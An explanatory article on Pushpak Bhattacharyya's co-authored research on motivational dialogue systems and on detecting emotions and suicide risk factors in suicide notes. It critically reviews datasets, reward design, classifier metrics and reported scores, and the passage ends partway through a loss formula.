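# Pushpak Bhattacharyya's research on mental-health dialogue and the detection of distress in text

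## What did Pushpak Bhattacharyya work on in mental health, and with whom?

Pushpak Bhattacharyya (3 July 1962 – 5 October 2025) was an Indian computer scientist who worked on natural language processing, the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. He was a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay and directed IIT Patna from 2015 to 2021; Srivastava (2021), in *TN Singh becomes new director of IIT Patna*, reported that his successor took charge on 10 September 2021. In 2016–17 he was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main international society. *Obituary Prof. Pushpak Bhattacharyya* (2025), from the Indian National Academy of Engineering (INAE), gives his dates of birth and death and lists his best-known subjects: machine translation for Indian languages, sarcasm detection, and IndoWordNet, a lexical database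 covering many Indian languages. ACL's *In Memory of Professor Pushpak Bhattacharyya* gives the same date of death. When he died he was chairing the Reserve Bank of India's committee on responsible and ethical AI in finance, according to IIT Kanpur's *OBITUARY NEWS*.

Mental health was a small part of his output, and neither INAE nor ACL mentions it. From 2020 onwards, though, he regularly co-authored papers on how a program might answer distressed people with encouragement, and on how a program might recognise emotions and risk factors in suicide notes.

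### From sentiment in dialogue to distress

Both lines of research grew out of work on sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative in tone) and on emotion, which divides feelings more finely. Bhattacharyya had worked with Tulika Saha and Sriparna Saha at IIT Patna on how a conversational program could use its user's feelings. *A Shoulder to Cry on* (Saha, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on supportive dialogue, traces its method to those studies. The earlier systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for each response and adjusts to make high-reward responses more likely. For conversations with a practical task, the team had included the user's sentiment in the reward. The 2022 assistant also has a reward for sentiment, but its purpose is to comfort the user.

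Bhattacharyya's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2020 paper on personalised dialogue by Tulika Saha, Saraansh Chopra, Sriparna Saha and Bhattacharyya. A year later, the same four and Pankaj Kumar published a dataset of motivational conversations.

Work on suicide notes began even closer to ordinary emotion detection. In 2020 Soumitra Ghosh, Asif Ekbal, Bhattacharyya and five others, including Sriparna Saha, published a collection of 18,921 English tweets, each labelled with one of six basic emotions or with "others". *CEASE* (Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya, 2020) applied similar kinds of neural network to sentences from suicide notes, with 15 labels instead of seven. The technical task was almost the same, but the consequences of a mistake were different.

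### The papers and their authors

Bhattacharyya's core papers on mental health are three on supportive dialogue, all with Tulika Saha as first author, and six on suicide notes, all with Ghosh as first author.

| Year | Line | Paper | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Suicide notes | *CEASE* | Soumitra Ghosh, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
| 2021 | Dialogue | *A Large-Scale Dataset for Motivational Dialogue System* | Tulika Saha, Saraansh Chopra, Sriparna Saha, Pushpak Bhattacharyya, Pankaj Kumar |
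| 2022 | Dialogue | *A Shoulder to Cry on* | Tulika Saha, Saichethan Miriyala Reddy, Anindya Sundar Das, Sriparna Saha, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
| 2022 | Suicide notes | *A Multitask Framework to Detect Depression, Sentiment and Multi-label Emotion from Suicide Notes* | Soumitra Ghosh, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
| 2022 | Suicide notes | *CARES* (causes of emotions) | Soumitra Ghosh, Swarup Roy, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
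| 2022 | Suicide notes | *Am I No Good?* (feelings of being a burden and of not belonging) | Soumitra Ghosh, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
| 2022 | Suicide notes | *EM-PERSONA* (personality types) | Soumitra Ghosh, Dhirendra Kumar Maurya, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
| 2023 | Dialogue | *Mental Health Disorder Identification From Motivational Conversations* | Tulika Saha, Saichethan Miriyala Reddy, Sriparna Saha, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |
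| 2023 | Suicide notes | *VAD-assisted multitask transformer framework* (emotions and their intensity) | Soumitra Ghosh, Asif Ekbal, Pushpak Bhattacharyya |

Some other papers with Ekbal's group fall between the two lines of research, because they detect emotions in conversations about mental health. For *EmoInHindi*, Singh, Priya and colleagues (2022) collected 1,814 Hindi dialogues on mental-health and legal counselling for crime victims, using the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the machine. In *COMMA-DEER*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2022) looked for emotional reasoning, the habit of treating a feeling as proof that something is true.

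From 2024, his mental-health papers had different co-authors, several of them at IIT Bombay, and most dealt with social media. In *Mental Disorder Classification via Temporal Representation of Text*, Kumar, Maharaj and colleagues (2024) turned each person's posts into a sequence of numbers over time, so that a model could use the rise and fall of sentiment. They reported that their method needed at least 330 times less computation than the leading methods. In *ReDepress*, Agarwal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) studied relapse into depression, and mental-health professionals labelled 204 Reddit users for the study.

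Two further papers from 2025 report tests of large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind chatbots. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025; a variant spelling of Bhattacharyya's surname) had experts mark the depressive passages in 1,017 posts and match them to 12 symptoms, then used these annotations to judge commercial models' explanations. In *PRIME*, Oram, Padole and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 models could work out what a post about mental health implies or takes for granted.

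### How much of this was his own work?

Bhattacharyya is the last author on eight of the nine core papers and fourth of five on the other. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work and the last is often the supervisor or a senior colleague, so his position fits a senior role. But the convention is loose, and author order does not show who chose a label set, designed a reward or drafted an ethical statement.

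The volume of his output also suggests that his role in the mental-health papers was probably guidance. The database csauthors.net, in *Pushpak Bhattacharyya*, lists at least 729 papers between 1993 and 2025, though it includes preprints and so counts some work twice. For 2022, the year of five of the nine core papers, dblp lists 62 journal and conference papers, more than one a week. He can hardly have labelled data or written code for many of them, and INAE credits him with guiding more than 300 students. The decisions in these papers therefore belong to the teams and don't necessarily reflect his personal views.

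His interest in mental health seems not to have depended on his running IIT Patna. *A Shoulder to Cry on* already lists his affiliation as IIT Bombay, and he kept publishing on depression there with new colleagues. Ghosh and Ekbal also continued working on mental health without him, most recently in *Just a Scratch* (2025), on detecting self-harm in social-media posts.

Ekbal's group at IIT Patna has produced similar work that could be confused with the papers above, but Bhattacharyya did not co-author it. *Help Me Heal* (Mishra, Priya and Ekbal, 2023) presents a polite and empathetic dialogue system that offers crime victims mental-health and legal counselling. *e-THERAPIST* (Mishra, Priya and colleagues, 2023) presents a psychotherapy dialogue system that adapts its manner to the user's gender, age, persona and sentiment. Priyanshu Priya, Mauajama Firdaus and Ekbal made POEM, a set of about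 5,000 English dialogues labelled for politeness and emotion, which Deccan Herald reported on.

### The shortage of care

The dialogue papers begin with the argument that there are too few mental-health professionals and that stigma keeps many people from seeing them. Saha and colleagues write that about 970 million people worldwide have a mental or neural disorder and that poor access, stigma and prejudice probably limit clinical care to 15% of those affected. For these numbers they cite only a statistics page on the blog of SingleCare, a prescription-discount company, so the figures are best treated as a rough indication of scale. Many people turn instead to online forums, where other members mean well but often lack training. The team wanted a virtual assistant to be a first point of contact for people without professional care and to assist professionals without replacing them.

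Deccan Herald reports that India has 0.3 psychiatrists per 100,000 people and cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 7.5% of the population has some form of mental illness. Those figures imply one psychiatrist for roughly 333,000 people, of whom some 25,000 would have a mental illness. This crude calculation leaves out psychologists, counsellors and general doctors, and many of the 25,000 would not need a psychiatrist, but no plausible correction would make the supply adequate.

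Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya had a somewhat different motive for their work on suicide notes. They wanted to understand the state of mind of people close to suicide, and they knew of no openly accessible collection of notes for researchers. A shortage of clinicians is a reason to want automatic screening, but people usually read a suicide note after its writer has died, so a model that analyzes notes well does not by itself extend care to anyone.

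### How researchers measure a classifier

Most of these papers report the performance of a classifier, a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns from a very large body of text and training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. MentaLLaMA, one of the models that Oram and colleagues tested, is a version of Meta's general model LLaMA-2 fine-tuned on mental-health material from social media.

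Suppose people have labelled 10 of 100 forum messages "urgent" and the other 90 "ordinary". Accuracy is the share of messages that a classifier labels correctly. A program that labels every message ordinary is 90% accurate but finds none of the urgent ones. That 90% is the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common category, and a useful classifier has to improve on it in some way.

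Now suppose that a trained classifier marks 12 messages as urgent and is right about 6 of them. It has missed 4 urgent messages and raised 6 false alarms, so its accuracy is also 90%. To separate the two programs one needs precision, the share of the classifier's "urgent" labels that are correct (6 of 12, or 0.50), and recall, the share of truly urgent messages that it found (6 of 10, or 0.60). F1 combines them:

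F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the urgent category this gives 0.55, and for the ordinary category it gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.74, so the rare category counts as much as the common one. The program that always answers "ordinary" has the same accuracy, but it scores 0 on the urgent category and 0.95 on the ordinary one, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.

All these scores treat the human labels as correct, so annotator agreement matters. This is how often people who label the same text independently choose the same category. If two annotators each mark 10 of the 100 messages as urgent but have only 6 in common, they agree on those 6 and on 86 ordinary messages, or 92%. Two people who each assigned 10 "urgent" labels at random would agree about 82% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most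 agreement beyond chance that was possible, which here gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Oram and colleagues report real cases of both effects. One of their tasks asked whether a reply agreed with a Reddit post, with 700 examples of agreement and 700 of disagreement. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had an accuracy of 0.50 when given no worked examples, with an F1 of 0.67 for "disagree" and 0.00 for "agree". A model that always answered "disagree" would get the same scores. The larger version of MentaLLaMA, prompted to reason step by step, scored 0.96, matching the two master's students used as the human comparison.

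The team's hardest task concerned the beliefs that a post takes for granted. A psychiatrist and a psychologist reached a kappa of 0.68 on it, compared with 0.79 for the two retired schoolteachers who labelled the agreement task. The students matched the final labels on only 68% of the items. The best model did slightly better at 71%, though that accuracy would be poor on the agreement task.

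## How does the motivational assistant choose its replies, and how good are they?

The virtual assistant in *A Shoulder to Cry on* first uses a classifier to label the conversation so far with one of four disorders: major depressive disorder, anxiety, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A text generator then produces a reply, with that label as part of its input. According to IIITB (2024), the Bangalore institute where Tulika Saha became a professor, the project was part of her doctoral thesis and won her an award from Nasscom, India's software industry association.

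### From forum threads to two-person conversations

The training data came from PsychCentral, a forum where anonymous members discuss their mental health. Saha and colleagues collected 10,000 threads from the subforums for the four disorders. Forum threads can involve many members, so the team hired three crowd-workers to rewrite them as conversations between two people. A psychiatrist at a government hospital helped draw up the rules. The person who started the thread became the support seeker, and the commenter who had the longest exchange with that person became the assistant.

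The crowd-workers also changed what the commenters had written. When one commenter wrote that nothing can change and people just have to struggle, they rewrote the comment to urge the seeker to fight back and be strong. They deleted medical advice, even if the seeker had asked for it, but kept suggestions to see a doctor. They also deleted the commenters' accounts of their own troubles, because a program has no such experiences. This avoids deceiving the seeker, but it removes much of what a peer forum offers, which is contact with someone who has been through the same thing. MotiVAte therefore reflects what the team thought a program should say more than how forum members comfort one another.

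The other workers then checked each worker's conversations, and the team kept only the 7,067 that everyone approved. The team reports the share that passed as "71% inter-annotator agreement", but this figure does not measure how often the checkers made the same decision. Two checkers who both reject a conversation agree with each other, yet their rejection lowers the figure. It also doesn't correct for chance agreement, as kappa does. If the checkers had approved almost everything out of habit, the figure would have been higher even though the dataset would have been worse.

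More than half of the conversations, 4,046, come from the depression subforum, and about 1,000 come from each of the other three. They average only 3.67 messages, but one seeker's message runs to 3,319 words. To handle long messages, the team summarised everything with BART-large, a summarising model fine-tuned on news articles, and trained the assistant on the summaries. Three raters from the team's own institutions scored the summaries of 100 conversations at 4.1 out of 5 for fluency and 3.65 for preserving the content, so the assistant learned from messages that had lost some of what people wrote.

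The team had already presented a similar dataset in their 2021 paper, *A Large-Scale Dataset for Motivational Dialogue System*, at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks. Srivastava, Neeraj and colleagues (2023) used that paper as their source for an overview of mental-health datasets in *AI4MH Tutorial*. The team did not cite it in their 2022 paper, where they describe their assistant as the first to offer motivational support to people with mental illness. That claim needs some qualification, given the earlier paper's title.

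### Assigning a disorder

The disorder labels come from the subforum in which each thread appeared, so the classifier predicts where someone chose to post. Nobody diagnosed the writers, and Saha and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have the condition they think they have.

It starts with BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of 768 numbers reflecting its meaning in context. To these the team added counts of each speaker's positive and negative utterances, which they obtained from VADER, a rule-based sentiment tool. A recurrent network processes each speaker's words in both directions. An attention mechanism then works out which parts of the text matter to which others. Each position in the text gets three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Multiplying a query by the keys gives relevance scores, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add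 up to 1, and the weights determine how much each value contributes to the result:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Self-attention takes its queries and keys from the same speaker, so the model can relate a seeker's latest message to that person's earlier ones. Cross-attention compares one speaker's queries with the other speaker's keys. The classifier joins the results for both speakers and scores each disorder.

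To reduce the imbalance between disorders, the team used only half of the depression conversations. They trained the classifier on 70% of the remaining 5,067 conversations and tested it on the rest. Depression accounted for about 2,023 of them, so always answering "depression" would be right about 40% of the time if the test set had the same mix. The classifier's accuracy was 48.73% after the seeker's first message, 51.33% after the second and 60.49% on the whole conversation.

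The low first figure matters most because the assistant has to answer the first message, when the label is wrong about half the time. The average conversation contains fewer than two messages from the seeker, so the 60% figure mostly applies when there are no replies left to choose. That figure may also overstate how well the classifier works, because the whole conversation includes messages from the original helpers, who knew which subforum they were writing in.

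One of the published scores is probably a mistake. The reported F1 falls from 0.5035 after the first message to 0.4044 after two, although accuracy rises. Elsewhere in the paper, 0.5035 appears as the model's precision. A version with self-attention only has identical accuracy, precision and recall after the first message but an F1 of 0.3986, which is likely to be the correct figure for both.

Sentiment counts raised accuracy on whole conversations from 56.68% to 59.21%, and the two kinds of attention together added another 1.28 points. The test set had about 1,520 conversations, so sampling error alone is around 1.3 points for a single accuracy figure. This makes the benefit of attention less certain than that of sentiment, although the team reports that all its results passed a significance test.

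The classifier often confused depression with anxiety. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the similar words people use for the two conditions. Another reason may be that many people have both. A seeker quoted in the paper mentions PTSD, anxiety and depression in one sentence, but the classifier can assign only one label.

Other papers worked only on classification. Saha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Mental Health Disorder Identification From Motivational Conversations*, used a classifier with hierarchical attention, a design that usually weighs words within a message and then messages within a conversation. In the most recent work, *Does Sentiment and Emotion Affect Mental Health?* (2025), Pathak, Bhattacharjee and colleagues added emotion and sentiment tags to MotiVAte and trained one model to predict all three kinds of label. It identified disorders with a much higher accuracy, 89.12%.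 Tulika Saha and Sriparna Saha were co-authors, but Bhattacharyya was not. If they used all 7,067 conversations, the majority baseline was 57% rather than 40%, so the two accuracies are not directly comparable, but the difference in baselines is too small to explain the gap. The labels still come from the forum and are not diagnoses, even when a model predicts them more accurately.

### The reward for a hopeful reply

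The generator is the small version of DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations. Its input is the conversation so far, with markers for who is speaking and the predicted disorder. Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned it to make the words of the helper's actual reply (the reference reply) more probable. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a formula set the reward for each reply the model generated. The training objective combined both methods, which made the model less likely to increase its reward by generating replies that didn't sound like the reference replies.

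The reward is:

R = (r1(1 − α − β) + r2α + r3β) / 3

- r1 is BLEU-1, which measures how many of the generated reply's words also occur in the reference reply.
- r2 is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the two replies share in the same order, allowing for gaps.
- r3 is the sentiment score. It is 1 if a separate classifier labels the generated reply positive. If the label is negative, r3 is 1 − ss, where ss is that classifier's score for its answer.

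The weights α and β set the balance between the terms, but the authors do not report the values they used. Because the three weights add up to 1, dividing by 3 changes only the scale.

Suppose that a seeker writes, "My sister died last week." One possible reply is "You are strong, and better days are ahead." Another is "That is a terrible loss, and this week must be awful." Let α be 0.3 and β be 0.4, and suppose that both replies overlap equally with the reference, with r1 = 0.20 and r2 = 0.15. All these numbers are invented. If the sentiment classifier labels the first reply positive and the second negative with a score of 0.9, the rewards are:

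Positive reply: (0.20 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4) / 3 = 0.168

Negative reply: (0.20 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 3 = 0.048

Many bereaved people would prefer the sympathetic reply, but the cheerful one gets 3.5 times the reward. To match it, the sympathetic reply's r1 and r2 would have to add up to 1.55 instead of 0.35, which would make it nearly a copy of the reference.

r3 is calculated without the seeker's message, so "You are strong, and better days are ahead" gets the same sentiment score whether the seeker has lost a sister or failed a driving test. Context affects the reward only through r1 and r2, which compare the reply with one a helper wrote for that seeker, and word overlap is a crude measure of whether a reply fits. The sentiment classifier was also trained on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, where "terrible" and "awful" nearly always express disapproval,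 though in a conversation about grief they can express sympathy.

A reward could instead depend on how the seeker feels afterwards. *Sentiment-guided Commonsense-aware Response Generation for Mental Health Counseling* (2025) presents EmpRes, a system built on newer models that aims to make the seeker's sentiment more positive. Its developers tried it with people seeking support, which Saha's team did not do, and 91% of them found it effective.

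### Scores and sample replies

Saha and colleagues compared several versions of the generator on BLEU, ROUGE-L and perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words of the reference reply, and lower is better. A perplexity of 54 corresponds to a choice among 54 equally likely words at each step.

| Version | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DialoGPT | 0.085 | 0.087 | 66.82 |
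| With the disorder label | 0.093 | 0.094 | 68.03 |
| With the label and the sentiment reward only | 0.108 | 0.109 | 60.34 |
| With the label and the two overlap rewards | 0.127 | 0.114 | 59.16 |
| Full system | 0.132 | 0.117 | 54.27 |

The disorder label made little difference, unsurprisingly, since it was often wrong. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, but the reward included BLEU and ROUGE-L, so the full system had been trained on two of the measures in the table. The sentiment reward on its own also raised the overlap scores, probably because the crowd-workers had made the reference replies hopeful, so more positive replies shared more words with them.

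Even the best BLEU score is low in absolute terms, but this doesn't necessarily mean the replies are poor, because two good replies to the same message may share hardly any words. For the same reason, a rise from 0.085 to 0.132 is weak evidence that the replies became more helpful.

Human ratings are more informative. Three people rated 250 generated replies, and the full system averaged 3.9 for fluency, 3.82 for motivation and 2.63 for adaptability, apparently out of 5, the scale the team used for its summaries. Adaptability meant whether a reply fitted the current topic of the conversation. This is arguably the most important of the three for a person in distress, and it was clearly the weakest. The reward cannot be the only cause, since the full system still scored higher on adaptability than the versions without reinforcement learning. Shortened messages, unreliable labels and a small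 model probably all contributed. The raters were not clinicians or support seekers, and the team does not report how far they agreed.

One of the paper's sample replies shows poor adaptability. A seeker describes losing a job in 2010, followed by unmanageable depression and long-standing social anxiety. The full system's reply begins, "the voices you are describing are the voices of the past". The phrase could be a metaphor for painful memories, but the seeker had not described any voices, and hearing voices can be a symptom of psychosis. The rest of the reply is sensible: it suggests therapy if the seeker can afford it and says the seeker is not alone. None of the three reward terms measures whether a statement about the seeker is true, so a reply that invents a symptom can still be rewarded for its hopeful tone.

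The simpler versions also made things up. Plain DialoGPT congratulated the same seeker on having a degree and a job at a library. The version with the disorder label but no reinforcement learning gave arguably the best of the three replies, advising the seeker to see a therapist or doctor, who could review any medication. In the paper's other example, a mother who nearly died fears each night that she is seeing her daughter for the last time. The labelled version said it was sorry and called her a caring person, whereas the full system described something as "just perception", which could easily sound dismissive. Two examples prove little, but these do not support the authors' reason for choosing them, which was to show that the full system balanced optimism with attention to the seeker's state of mind.

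The team also found replies that repeated a phrase, as in "keep busy keep busy", and generic replies to people with anxiety or OCD, for whom there were fewer training examples.

### From DialoGPT to large language models

*Towards Motivational and Empathetic Response Generation in Online Mental Health Support* (2022) describes a related system that is meant to add the missing sympathy in a separate step. Tulika Saha, Vaibhav Gakhreja, Anindya Sundar Das, Souhitya Chakraborty and Sriparna Saha wrote this short paper without Bhattacharyya. It appeared at the information-retrieval conference SIGIR in the same month as *A Shoulder to Cry on*. The system, which was for people with depression, first generates a motivational reply using a sentiment reward, and a second model then rewrites it to acknowledge the person's feelings. Separating the steps makes sense because encouragement and acknowledgement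 can conflict, as in the example of the bereaved seeker. But the rewriting step can also put a kind sentence in front of a reply that still doesn't address the person's concern.

Two years later, in *We Care*, Moon and Bhattacharyya (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about 60 times as many parameters as the small DialoGPT, to write supportive replies. They trained it on MotiVAte and on HOPE, a set of 212 counselling sessions. The 2022 team had avoided therapy recommendations, but the new system replies in the style of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and question distorted patterns of thinking. Moon and Bhattacharyya present it only as a research demonstration.

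Their method first prompts a version of Mistral to identify the event that upset the person, the person's beliefs about it and the consequences. The model uses these to classify whether the thinking is distorted and, if so, in which of ten ways, such as assuming the worst or presuming to know what other people think. The method then prompts for a reply that explores the thought without judgement, questions it gently and suggests another way to see it. The system can also retrieve passages from mental-health documents to check and correct its answer.

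The replies appeared much more reliable than the analyses behind them. Two annotators gave the Mistral replies between 7.9 and 8.9 out of 10 on the three CBT steps. But one evaluator checked 200 of the analyses and found that the model had identified the person's beliefs correctly in only 52.5% of them and the distorted passage in 41.2%. Its F1 for naming the type of distortion was 30.9%. A reply can therefore be fluent and follow the form of CBT while questioning a belief that the person does not hold, which is similar to the error about the voices.

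The other half of *We Care* is about detecting depression in YouTube video diaries. Moon and Bhattacharyya added 300 videos to an existing set of 961 and combined audio, images and transcripts in one model. Its F1 was 67.8%, against 60.1% for audio, the best single source. As with MotiVAte, the labels depend largely on how people describe themselves, because the team found videos through searches such as "my depression story". Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Multimodal Machine Learning in Mental Health*, credit what appears to be this study with a gain of 4.3 points over the best earlier type of model. That figure seems to compare the new result with an older one of 63.5% on the original 961 videos. The older type of model scored 65.4% on the extended set, so the gain on the same videos is 2.4 points.

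Supportive dialogue systems have changed a great deal since 2022, and DialoGPT's scores are now of historical interest. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the current approach. Developers fine-tune a general large language model on counselling dialogues, often by training only a small set of added parameters. Many then use preference-based methods, in which the model learns from comparisons or ratings of whole replies. An expert comparing two replies can take the seeker's message into account, which Saha's sentiment term could not do. Some systems also look up crisis helplines or CBT worksheets before they answer, store information from earlier sessions and plan towards a goal over several conversations. The 2022 assistant had no memory beyond the current conversation.

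The data have also changed. Of the 31 dialogue datasets in the survey's main table, 21 are synthetic, usually meaning that a language model wrote them, and MotiVAte is not on the list. Synthetic dialogues don't expose real clients, and developers can produce them in large numbers; one Chinese collection has 2.3 million. But Hu and colleagues warn that emotions in these dialogues tend to improve more smoothly than in real therapy. The crowd-workers who edited despair out of the PsychCentral threads may have introduced a milder form of the same distortion.

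Methods for evaluating replies have improved less than methods for generating them. Researchers still report BLEU and ROUGE, and they increasingly ask another language model to rate qualities such as empathy and helpfulness. This is cheaper than hiring three people to read 250 replies, but Hu and colleagues note that the model's ratings often agree poorly with experts' ratings. They recommend tests that follow a person over several sessions and check how a system handles a crisis.

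## What can a model detect in suicide notes?

Bhattacharyya's work on suicide notes involved classifiers, whose results are easier to measure than the quality of a generated supportive reply. Some of the models label single sentences by emotion, while others label whole notes, for example by whether the writer felt like a burden. All of them rely on one collection of notes, which the team built in 2020 and later enlarged.

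### The CEASE collection

Researchers had previously used 900 notes from a 2011 competition, but its organisers stopped distributing them. *CEASE, a Corpus of Emotion Annotated Suicide notes in English* (Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya, 2020) introduced a replacement of 2,393 sentences from about 205 notes, which came from news sites, blogs and a 1997 book by Marc Etkind. Some of the writers were famous, and a few of the texts were written days or months before the person died and were not suicide notes. The collection reflects what editors chose to publish, and nobody knows how typical those notes are.

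Three annotators gave each sentence one of 15 labels from the 2011 competition: six positive emotions, seven negative ones, and two neutral labels, "information" and "instructions". Their average kappa was 0.71. About 58% of the sentences received a neutral label, which left little data for the 13 emotions. Some sentences that the annotators marked as hopeful express hope about death itself, so a program that treated positive emotion as a sign of safety would misread them.

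The team trained three neural networks on 80% of the sentences. One detected short runs of words, and the other two processed the words of each sentence in order. The best system was an ensemble in which the three networks voted, and it labelled 60.17% of the 479 test sentences correctly. A majority baseline that always answered "information" would get 234 right (48.9%), only about 54 fewer than the ensemble. The difference is bigger in macro-F1, where the ensemble scored about 0.42 and the baseline would score 0.04, because it gets zero on the other 14 labels.

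The ensemble's performance varied greatly between labels:

| Label | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thankfulness | 30 | 8 | 0.94 |
| Love | 68 | 17 | 0.84 |
| Information | 936 | 234 | 0.73 |
| Hopefulness | 135 | 34 | 0.52 |
| Hopelessness | 68 | 17 | 0.40 |
| Sorrow | 244 | 61 | 0.24 |
| Blame | 38 | 9 | 0.15 |
| Fear | 23 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Pride | 13 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Abuse | 10 | 2 | 0.00 |

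None of the three neural networks correctly identified any sentence about pride, abuse or fear, although a simpler statistical model, logistic regression, found one of the three about pride. All three networks missed a plain statement about abuse in childhood, and one labelled it "information". A shortage of examples explains these scores of zero, but not the low score for sorrow, the most common emotion in the collection. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people usually express thanks and love in explicit words but often leave sorrow implicit. The ensemble was therefore best at recognising conventional phrases.

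### More notes and more labels

In 2021 the team released CEASE-v2.0, a larger version with 4,932 sentences. Annotators could give each sentence up to three emotions, in order of prominence. The team also added labels for depression, which are judgements about the text, not diagnoses. Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2022) report an agreement of 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, in *Deep cascaded multitask framework for detection of temporal orientation, sentiment and emotion*. This paper also studies suicide notes but is not in the table of core papers.

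The 2021 model was trained to predict emotion, depression and sentiment together. In this approach, called multitask learning, related tasks share parts of one network in the hope that each helps the others. The model's mean recall for emotions was 56.47%. Its sentiment accuracy was 65.33%, compared with 51.6% for always choosing the most common label. The team derived the sentiment labels from each sentence's main emotion, not from separate human judgements.

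The 2022 model replaced depression with time, meaning whether a sentence concerns the past, present or future. Its mean recall for emotions was 60.25% in the results table but 60.90% in the abstract. The lower figure fits the 3.78-point improvement the authors claim. Recall does not count false alarms, so a model can increase it by assigning more labels. F1, calculated for each sentence and then averaged, rose only from 51.8% to 52.3%.

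There were two other extensions of the work on these notes. In one, *CARES*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2022) looked for the causes of the emotions. The first task was to decide whether a sentence contained a cause, and the second was to mark the words that expressed it. They added 837 sentences from 67 notes in Hindi, Bengali and Telugu, bringing the total to 5,769 sentences. The best model was 83.20% accurate on the first task when it was trained to recognise emotions at the same time, and 81.73% when it was not.

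Finding the exact words was much harder. The best model marked exactly the same words as the annotators in 35.23% of cases. The paper's abstract instead reports a similarity score of 0.76, which gives credit for partial overlap. The team's conference poster has no majority baseline for the first task, and its scores combine all four languages. English makes up about 85% of the sentences, so the results are weak evidence of performance in the other three.

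In *EM-PERSONA*, Ghosh, Maurya and colleagues (2022) tried to infer the writers' personalities. They used the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people by four either-or choices, such as introversion or extraversion. The writers could not take the test, so three doctoral researchers in computer science and computational linguistics chose the types from the notes. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.58 to 0.66. The model also learned to predict each sentence's emotion, and its scores fell on all four choices when the team removed that task.

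The paper compares the model with other neural networks, but comparing it with the majority baseline is more revealing. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Choice | Split of notes | Baseline | EM-PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 285 to 71 | 44.5 | 47.44 |
| Sensing or intuition | 268 to 90 | 42.8 | 51.79 |
| Feeling or thinking | 238 to 119 | 40.0 | 49.02 |
| Perceiving or judging | 214 to 145 | 37.3 | 54.00 |

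The model beats this baseline on every choice, but a program that assigned labels at random, in proportion to how common they are, would score about 50 on each. If 20% of writers were extraverts and the program randomly labelled 20% of notes "extravert", its precision and recall would both be about 0.20 for extraverts and 0.80 for introverts. The two F1 scores would then average about 0.50, or 50 out of 100. Random guessing would therefore have beaten the model on two of the four choices. The authors say that personality is too complex for fixed binary categories and that reliable findings would need larger, more balanced collections.

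### Feelings of being a burden and of not belonging

*Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025), the most clinically motivated of these papers, studies online posts using categories from the interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner set out in 2005. According to the theory, people come to want to die when they persistently experience both perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness. The paper divides perceived burdensomeness into self-hate and the belief that one is a liability to others, and thwarted belongingness into loneliness and a lack of reciprocal love. The theory's third factor is an acquired capability for suicide, which can develop when painful experiences reduce a person's fear of death and increase their tolerance of pain.

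Ghosh, Ekbal and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Am I No Good?*, built a model to detect the first two factors and left the third for future work. Three annotators, two with doctorates and one graduate student, labelled 364 notes from CEASE-v2.0. They found perceived burdensomeness in 55 notes and thwarted belongingness in 60, with inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.79 and 0.76 respectively. Of the 364 notes, 17 had both and 266 had neither.

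If Joiner's theory is right, most of the writers had both feelings, but many probably did not write about them. An "absent" label therefore means that the note does not express the feeling, though the writer may still have had it.

#### The Hindi-English version

The team also translated the sentences into code-mixed text, because many people in India and neighbouring countries mix Hindi and English in everyday writing. The translators used Hindi grammar and kept some English noun phrases and adjectives. They rated one another's work at 4.31 out of 5 for fluency and 4.65 for preserving the meaning.

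The translations are of the same notes, mostly by people who wrote in English. They can test whether a model can handle mixed language, but they are poor evidence of how Hindi speakers express distress. Someone writing in Hindi might describe being a burden on a family quite differently.

#### How the model combines the note and its sentences

The model builds two summaries of each note. For the first, BERT converts the whole note into a list of numbers. For the second, a smaller network processes each sentence separately, and an attention mechanism relates it to BERT's summary, so the model can interpret the sentence using the rest of the note.

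Each sentence also has an emotion label and a time label, which the model turns into vectors and uses as attention queries. For example, if the labels are "guilt" and "future", the model can give more weight to words related to guilt or the future. Another network then produces the second summary from the sentences. The model combines both summaries and produces two outputs, one for each risk factor.

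During training, it minimises this quantity:

L = αL_PB + βL_TB + L_Diff

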